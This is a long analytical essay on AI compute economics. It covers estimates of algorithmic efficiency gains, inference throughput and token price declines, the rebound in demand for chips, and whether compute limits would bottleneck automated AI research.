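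The experiments above used small models and did not cover the methods behind current products. For recent commercial models, researchers have to rely on benchmarks, which usually become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and a model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark when the two are equal. Some models were tested on several benchmarks, which links the benchmarks and lets the scale compare models that never took the same test.

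They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the different sizes within each family in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

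e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold and the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1- to 50-fold. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all the models instead, they got 2.7-fold. They also calculated the rate for the models that made the best use of their compute, whether or not they were the most capable, and got ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

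In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher picked a level of capability, measured by an average of ten benchmarks, and found the first model to reach it. He then looked for later models that reached it with less compute, and fitted a line through these models to estimate the yearly saving. He repeated this for a series of levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median saving was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels with the best data was almost 60-fold.

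In the full version, the results for single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute, a gap too large to be a week of algorithmic progress. A critic in the comments argued that the overall result depended on models that used compute inefficiently, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Scher left both out and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic's other objections remain unresolved, namely that newer models may do better partly because developers train them for the benchmarks or because test questions have leaked into the training data.

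Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and found a median of about tenfold, but considered it unreliable. Scher replied that their preferred method estimated k from only 12 Llama models. Neither dataset is good enough to establish which estimate is right.

The two rates also measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a laboratory do something no model has done before. Catching up should be faster, because a follower like DeepSeek can skip many failed experiments and learn from the leader's model.

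Distillation makes this difference especially large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT model and took 3 percent of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI's review. A dataset of training runs would show this as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though DistilBERT depended on BERT and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute. Followers can use distillation to train models with fewer chips, but the leader has no better model to distill from.

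Still, distillation may not explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, and including those models changed their estimate from sixfold to about fivefold. But developers don't always disclose distillation, so the original data probably included some distilled models too.

DeepSeek-V3 also looks less exceptional when compared with the rate of catch-up progress. At the illustrative rate of threefold a year, most of its compute saving over GPT-4o was unexplained. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, seven months of progress cuts the compute needed almost sixfold, which is within the estimated saving of 3 to 15 times. The higher rate is the fairer comparison because DeepSeek was catching up.

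### Gains after pre-training

Both benchmark studies include some gains from post-training, the stage after pre-training, but can't measure those gains properly because developers publish very little about how much compute they use at this stage. Scher counted only pre-training compute for most models, assuming the rest was usually less than a tenth as much. For a model like Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training, this makes the methods look more efficient than they were.

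The few available estimates are rough. Epoch AI's review cites estimates from 2023 that individual techniques gave gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. The first reasoning models' roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks is within that range. Anthropic has used a figure of threefold a year for post-training in its safety policy, but called it informal and didn't explain it.

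Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, surpassed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But it wrote so many more tokens that answering the same questions cost more. A laboratory short of chips may therefore need those it saves in training to serve customers.

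### The estimates compared

Estimates of algorithmic progress are often near three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei and a threefold estimate based on prices. These figures cover different periods and different kinds of efficiency, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. As a check, he compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute but scored much lower on a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies two- to fivefold a year.

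For a frontier lab that can't get more chips, the tenfold guess is probably too high. It includes gains that depended on growing compute, gains from copying stronger models, and gains that increase the cost of each answer. The retraining experiments avoid most of these problems, but their rates of 1.3- to 1.6-fold are probably too low because they come from tiny models and leave out post-training. A few-fold a year seems the most reasonable estimate, and the rate would probably fall if compute stopped growing.

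In the table, some yearly rates are conversions from halving times or totals.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, by retraining | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, by statistical fit | Up to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.8–6× (80%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, by statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%); later 1.5–64× |
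| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, mainly by retraining | 2012–2023 | 1.3× | Not available |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training with growing budgets, by extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (sensitivity test) |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, by retraining | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, by benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
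| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models making the best use of compute, by benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | Catching up to a level already reached | 2023–2025 | 16–60×; best guess 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | Recent years | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

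## Falling prices and rising demand for AI processing

Better algorithms also reduce the compute a trained model uses to answer each question. By most estimates, the price of a given level of performance falls severalfold a year, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute triples or quadruples each year. If cheaper processing causes part of that growth, better algorithms free up fewer chips than they would if demand stayed the same.

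### More tokens from the same chips

When generating text, a chip spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Batching requests lets many users share each read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

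At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes 0.87 milliseconds, and writing 1,000 tokens takes 0.87 seconds of reading however many users share it. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading their own key-value cache, and about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so a batch of B users takes whichever is longer:

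reading: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Time | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Going from 100 to 869 users raises the rack's total output sixfold and slows each user by less than a third. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone without raising total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 users, so agents with long records gain much less from sharing a rack.

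Part of this efficiency comes from processing new prompts and writing other users' answers at the same time. This works because processing prompts mainly takes arithmetic, while writing answers mainly takes memory bandwidth. For 869 users, the rack needs 1.3 seconds to do both at once, compared with 2.2 seconds to do one after the other.

Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks a small model's drafts, also gets more tokens from each read of the large model's weights. Epoch AI reports that the best versions triple the writing speed at a fixed batch size. Processing prompts takes as long as before, so total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold. Checking the drafts takes extra arithmetic on the same otherwise idle circuits that batching uses, so the gains from the two methods don't simply multiply.

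Smaller number formats reduce the amount of data to read. At 16 bits per parameter, each read of Kimi K2.6 would take 3.5 milliseconds instead of 0.87. Measured gains can be much smaller than this calculated one. Kübler and colleagues got about 15 percent more tokens when they halved only the key-value cache.

Models with fewer active parameters need less arithmetic for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about a thirty-first of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters could be just as good with far fewer than a trillion. Dylan Patel says that GPT-5.4 has fewer active parameters than GPT-4, released three years earlier, and that an H100 can therefore generate more tokens with the newer and much better model.

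Actual systems fall well short of the ideal figures in the table. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and concluded that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. With these corrections and speculative decoding, it estimates 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Even that looks high, because at Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens, each chip would bring in about $80 an hour, which doesn't fit Epoch AI's guess that the model sells for little more than it costs to run. Either the chips produce far fewer tokens in practice or they often sit idle for lack of demand.

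### Chips designed for inference

Blackwell chips can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, and the 72 chips in a rack exchange data fast enough to share one large model. The newer GB300 rack does 4-bit arithmetic 50 percent faster than the GB200 and has about 50 percent more memory, but it reads that memory at the same speed. As a result, it processes prompts faster and holds more requests at once, but takes just as long to read the parameters for each new token.

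Arithmetic speed is therefore a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. Epoch AI has built an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to its *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Because the hardware was better balanced, each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

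### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of the fall in price differ widely. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a benchmark. Reaching GPT-3's score on a test of general knowledge cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $2 in March 2023. The price of reaching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

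Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole benchmark instead of the token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, then fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. They transformed the scores first, because a gain from 90 to 95 percent is harder than one from 50 to 55.

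In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the prices of AI models with a method that statisticians use for computers, whose quality also improves quickly. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of capability and estimated how list prices changed from month to month for models at the same point on that scale. His index covers models at all prices, not only the cheapest.

| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Price divided by, per year |
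|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9–900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Zhu | Average token at constant capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1–2.4) |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to newer models using more tokens, which a price per token doesn't reflect. They also had far more models per benchmark, and their data begin later. Prices fell very steeply in the early years. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report in which the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

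How fast prices fall also depends on the score chosen. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. New capabilities start out expensive, so their prices have further to fall.

Zhu's rate is lower partly because he averages over all models. But even the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 37 percent a year, so the later period probably matters as well. Half of the fall in his index came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though seven months are too few to establish that the trend has ended.

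Zhu also found signs that questions from six of his main benchmarks had leaked into training data. Without those benchmarks, the price fell by about 30 percent a year instead of 40. However, he uses list prices and counts every model equally, and in a small sample from 2025 the price fell faster when he gave popular models more weight.

The cost of running a whole benchmark is the most useful of these measures for estimating how much work a chip can do, because it includes the extra tokens.

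### Chips, software and competition

Price also depends on the seller's profit margin. Gundlach and colleagues separate margins from technical progress by looking at open models. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divide the fall in open models' prices by the fall in computing hardware prices, about 30 percent a year, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. Where prices across the whole market fell faster than those of open models, they attribute the difference to competition.

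| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Lower profit margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The two figures for algorithms agree closely, but each has a 90 percent interval from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. Both may also include some progress in chips, because the hardware figure leaves out some of the improvements in memory and links. If chips in those years gained another 1.8-fold from better balance, as Epoch AI's index suggests for the latest year, the gain from algorithms would shrink to about 1.8-fold.

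Developers also achieve some of the saving by using more compute in training. They can train a small model on far more text than its size would normally justify, or distil a large model into a small one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, as a reason not to read price falls as pure efficiency gains. This is worthwhile for a model with many users, but it moves part of the demand for chips from serving to training.

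### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price of each. Suppose that an older model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, for one cent. A reasoning model charges only $2 per million but writes 20,000 tokens, so its answer costs four cents. The token has become five times cheaper and the answer four times more expensive. (The numbers are invented.)

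Agents add to costs because they reread their earlier work at every step. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps writes 50,000 tokens in total but reads about 1.2 million. Stored keys and values make this rereading cheap, but not free. In one set of coding tasks, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that rereading accounted for 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the cost at the lowest reasoning effort. Newly written text accounted for under 4 percent of the tokens but more than half of the cost.

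The choice of model and setup makes an even larger difference. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced data-analysis tasks at the list prices of October 2026. A run cost $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

Costs have risen for people who always use the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year. On the science questions, scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost, so roughly half of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

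The price of completing a task at a given level of performance has fallen sharply. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year, comparing all models and reasoning settings. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it was rising or falling. His data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest options, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

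Frontier AI models may cost more to use simply because they are doing longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3 percent as much as human labour on tasks they complete successfully half the time, and that this share hasn't grown as the tasks have got longer. Each longer task still takes more chip time.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it. The rebound effect is the part of a saving that this extra use cancels. If the price of processing falls tenfold and use rises twentyfold, spending doubles:

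1/10 × 20 = 2

| Rise in use after a tenfold fall in price | Spending compared with before | Share of the saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 5-fold | 50% | 44% |
| 10-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 20-fold | 200% | 211% |

The same arithmetic applies to chips if the price fell because each token needs a tenth as much compute as before. A price cut from lower profit margins saves no compute, so any extra use needs more chips.

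The figures for 2025 and 2026 resemble the last row of the table. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, and up from $433 million in all of 2023. If these rates described the same activity, spending per token would have fallen by 60 to 70 percent a year even as total spending rose.

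Falling prices and rising spending don't quite describe the same activity, however. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so most of the growth in spending could come from research.

Revenue is better evidence of customer demand. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and would have added more with more compute. Patel calculates that ten more months of growth at that rate would require about $40 billion a year of extra compute, or four gigawatts. In March, OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, and he expected both to have at least five by the end of the year.

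### Why old chips became more expensive to rent

Patel estimates that owning and running an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.40 an hour if it lasts five years. It rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Nvidia triples or quadruples its chips' performance every two years but raises their prices by much less, so older chips should lose value quickly. By that reasoning, the H100 would have rented for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. The investor Michael Burry has argued that such chips remain useful for three years or less.

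Instead, some AI laboratories signed two- to three-year contracts for chips that were already about two years old, at up to $2.40 an hour, a dollar above cost. According to Patel, buyers couldn't get enough new chips, so the rent depended on how much an old one could earn. An H100 running GPT-5.4 produces more tokens than one running GPT-4, and customers will pay more for the results.

The $2.40 figure is the highest Patel had seen, not an average, and his firm sells data on this industry. Long contracts keep most chips off the market, so a few desperate buyers can push up the price of the rest. Still, Chiam and colleagues also found short-term rental prices rising, and when they asked every small cloud company they knew for a few chips, all had sold out.

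Rents for the oldest chips rose in early 2026. They should have been the first to fall if efficient software had left many chips idle, so the rise means that demand had grown faster than efficiency and new supply combined. It doesn't show why demand grew.

### Other reasons for the growth

Falling prices may explain little of the rise in demand. Chiam and colleagues attribute it to more capable models and the spread of agents, and Patel says that nearly all use and revenue go to the best models. If customers mainly wanted cheap tokens, few would choose a model that costs 150 times as much per task as GLM.

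But cheap processing makes capable models practical. At GPT-3's 2021 price of $60 per million tokens, a single run of the 50-step agent described above would have cost about $76. Developers can use the same efficiency gain to lower the price of an answer or to let the model reason for longer at the old price, in which case the rebound takes the form of greater capability.

Some of the spending depends on investors' hopes. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in his interview with Dylan Patel that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. At $10 billion to $13 billion a year to rent a gigawatt, either company could pay for its compute in 2026 without earning anything. According to Dylan Patel, sellers of compute had turned OpenAI away for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and changed their minds once it had the money. Chip orders can therefore fall when funding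 falls, even if customers keep using AI as before.

Demand could also level off. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips installed by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. On these figures, the chips could handle today's traffic except for very long requests, though the figures may be too high for the reasons above.

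A lasting shortage would then depend on demand from agents. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. It is uncertain whether other professions will start using AI this heavily. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

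It is hard to tell from public data how much lower prices affect demand and how much better models do, because the two usually arrive together. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch, but it was also the better model. A clean test would need large price cuts on models that otherwise stayed the same, but Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year. Many people also pay a fixed monthly subscription, so they see no price per token.

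The balance between supply and demand could change quickly. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce with a given model to grow 3.4-fold a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, capacity at that level would grow about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as the number of tokens people use. If growth in use slowed to fivefold a year and both of those rates held, capacity would double relative to demand every year, and the shortage of chips for serving customers could end without any additional fabs.

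## Automated research with a limited supply of chips

Algorithms improve as researchers find better methods, and AI systems have started to do some of that research. If they took over most of it, a laboratory could greatly expand its research capacity without hiring anyone, and algorithmic efficiency might keep improving quickly even if the supply of chips hardly grew. But these systems need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas.

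### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion.

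OpenAI's most expensive final training run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $400 million, most of the half billion dollars that OpenAI spent on final runs.

Final runs took a larger share at MiniMax, at 22.6 percent, but Denain and Wu trace much of the difference to its video models. Without the cost of training those, the share falls to about 12 percent, close to the figures for Z.ai and OpenAI. (This is a lower bound, because the research budget still includes work on video.)

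Research budgets have grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's total computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI.

A slowdown in chip production wouldn't immediately stop these budgets from growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent after five years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). After that, more compute for research would have to come from the compute that serves customers or from slower growth in training runs.

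Automating research would probably not free up many of the chips used for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, projects that the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run the AI researchers. These are guesses about a future company, but even forecasters who expect rapid automation think testing ideas will take several times as much compute as generating them.

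### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although it was better at many tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to the methods behind reasoning models. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training took only about 1 percent of the total, tripling it added only about 2 percent, far less than tripling pre-training would have added.

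OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more high-quality problems to train on and more testing, and each test takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been better at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

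OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could also use a smaller final run, but it would have had trouble running the experiments that made it possible.

The saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months, and tripling it after that would take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

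### What more researchers can do with the same chips

Economists use a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, or the speed at which algorithms improve. K is research compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The value of r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually measure this by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

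Suppose that K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. With a = 0.5 and r = −1, and K held at 1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times as much labour raises Y to 1.82, 100 times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2. It's as if every project took a month of thinking and a month of experiments. Researchers who thought infinitely fast would still have to wait a month for the results, so they could finish at most twice as many projects.

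With r = 0.5, compute and labour replace each other easily, and the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √L)²

Now 100 times as much labour makes research about 30 times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. The table gives the speed of research for several values of r, with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
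|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

For any r below zero, the limit is a^(1/r) times the amount of compute. A laboratory close to its limit could speed up research only by getting more chips or using them better. But the rows from −0.4 to 0 differ little at ten times the labour, so a laboratory could automate a lot of research before it learned which row applied to it.

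### Opposite results from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assembled 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering each company's headcount, average pay and training compute, and the rental price of its chips.

The method relies on companies using more of whatever becomes cheaper. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use four times as much research compute per employee if the elasticity is 2, but only about 40 percent more if it is 0.5. The estimated elasticity across the 27 observations was 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. By this estimate, AI researchers could speed up progress without limit on a fixed number of chips.

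But the largest models have also grown, and a test on a small model may not show how well a method works on a very large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute. They defined this number as research compute divided by training compute, so it falls when training runs grow but research compute doesn't. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

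The results differ because, over the decade, an operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so much. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over the same period. If compute is priced per operation, they seem to have been replacing staff with a cheaper input. But they were also spending more of their budgets on compute as the price of an experiment rose, probably because they couldn't do without it.

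Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would leave the estimates unchanged, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The assumption is a particular problem for the experiments version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation. Whitfill and Wu therefore can't observe how companies respond when that number changes, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

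The other estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 implies a limit on speed, but at 0.89, with a = 0.5, the limit would be more than 300 times the current speed. The standard error is also large enough that the true elasticity could be 1 or slightly more.

The difference matters because discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. If the elasticity is above 1, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and the extra research may outpace the growing difficulty. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

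### Ways around the limit

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, some forecasters used elasticities estimated for other industries. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a limit of about six times the current speed. Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates understate what AI researchers could do.

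Davidson's simplest objection is that the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in the studies, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Elasticities also tend to be higher in longer studies, because companies have time to reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have. In manufacturing this takes years, but he thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

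The studies also measured the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. Factories have no obvious equivalent, which is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but eight guesses are a weak basis for replacing it.

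Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a reply to sceptics who might object that only near-frontier experiments count and that their number stays fixed.

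His reply makes it hard to believe the implication of the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, that near-frontier experiments are indispensable. But it doesn't show that research could continue at the same pace with fixed compute. Laboratories were adding staff and chips throughout that decade, and some of the measured progress came from old inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew.

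Davidson guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0, based on which speed limits he finds believable. A limit below ten times the current speed seems implausible to him, and even one below 30 times seems doubtful. These are judgements informed by conversations with researchers, not measurements.

They also depend on the weight a, which he sets at 0.5 throughout. If companies divide their money efficiently, the weight on labour should equal its share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put a at two thirds, and for r = −0.2 the limit would fall from 32 to 7.6. Some values in Davidson's range for r would then give limits that he considers implausibly low, so either r is closer to zero than he thinks or the limit is that low.

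He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the usual threefold improvement a year, that would take more than ten years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 percent, and more than ten years into one at about 20 percent.

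### How much compute past innovations needed

Experiments would limit progress less if researchers could develop most new methods on a few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations in the original paper's experiments and records the speed of the hardware.

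Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

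Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict cap on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is encouraging for a laboratory short of chips, but half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett counts a minor adjustment and the Transformer equally. He also had to rely on published successes, which leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at large scale. The catalogue excludes post-training and anything that closed laboratories did not publish.

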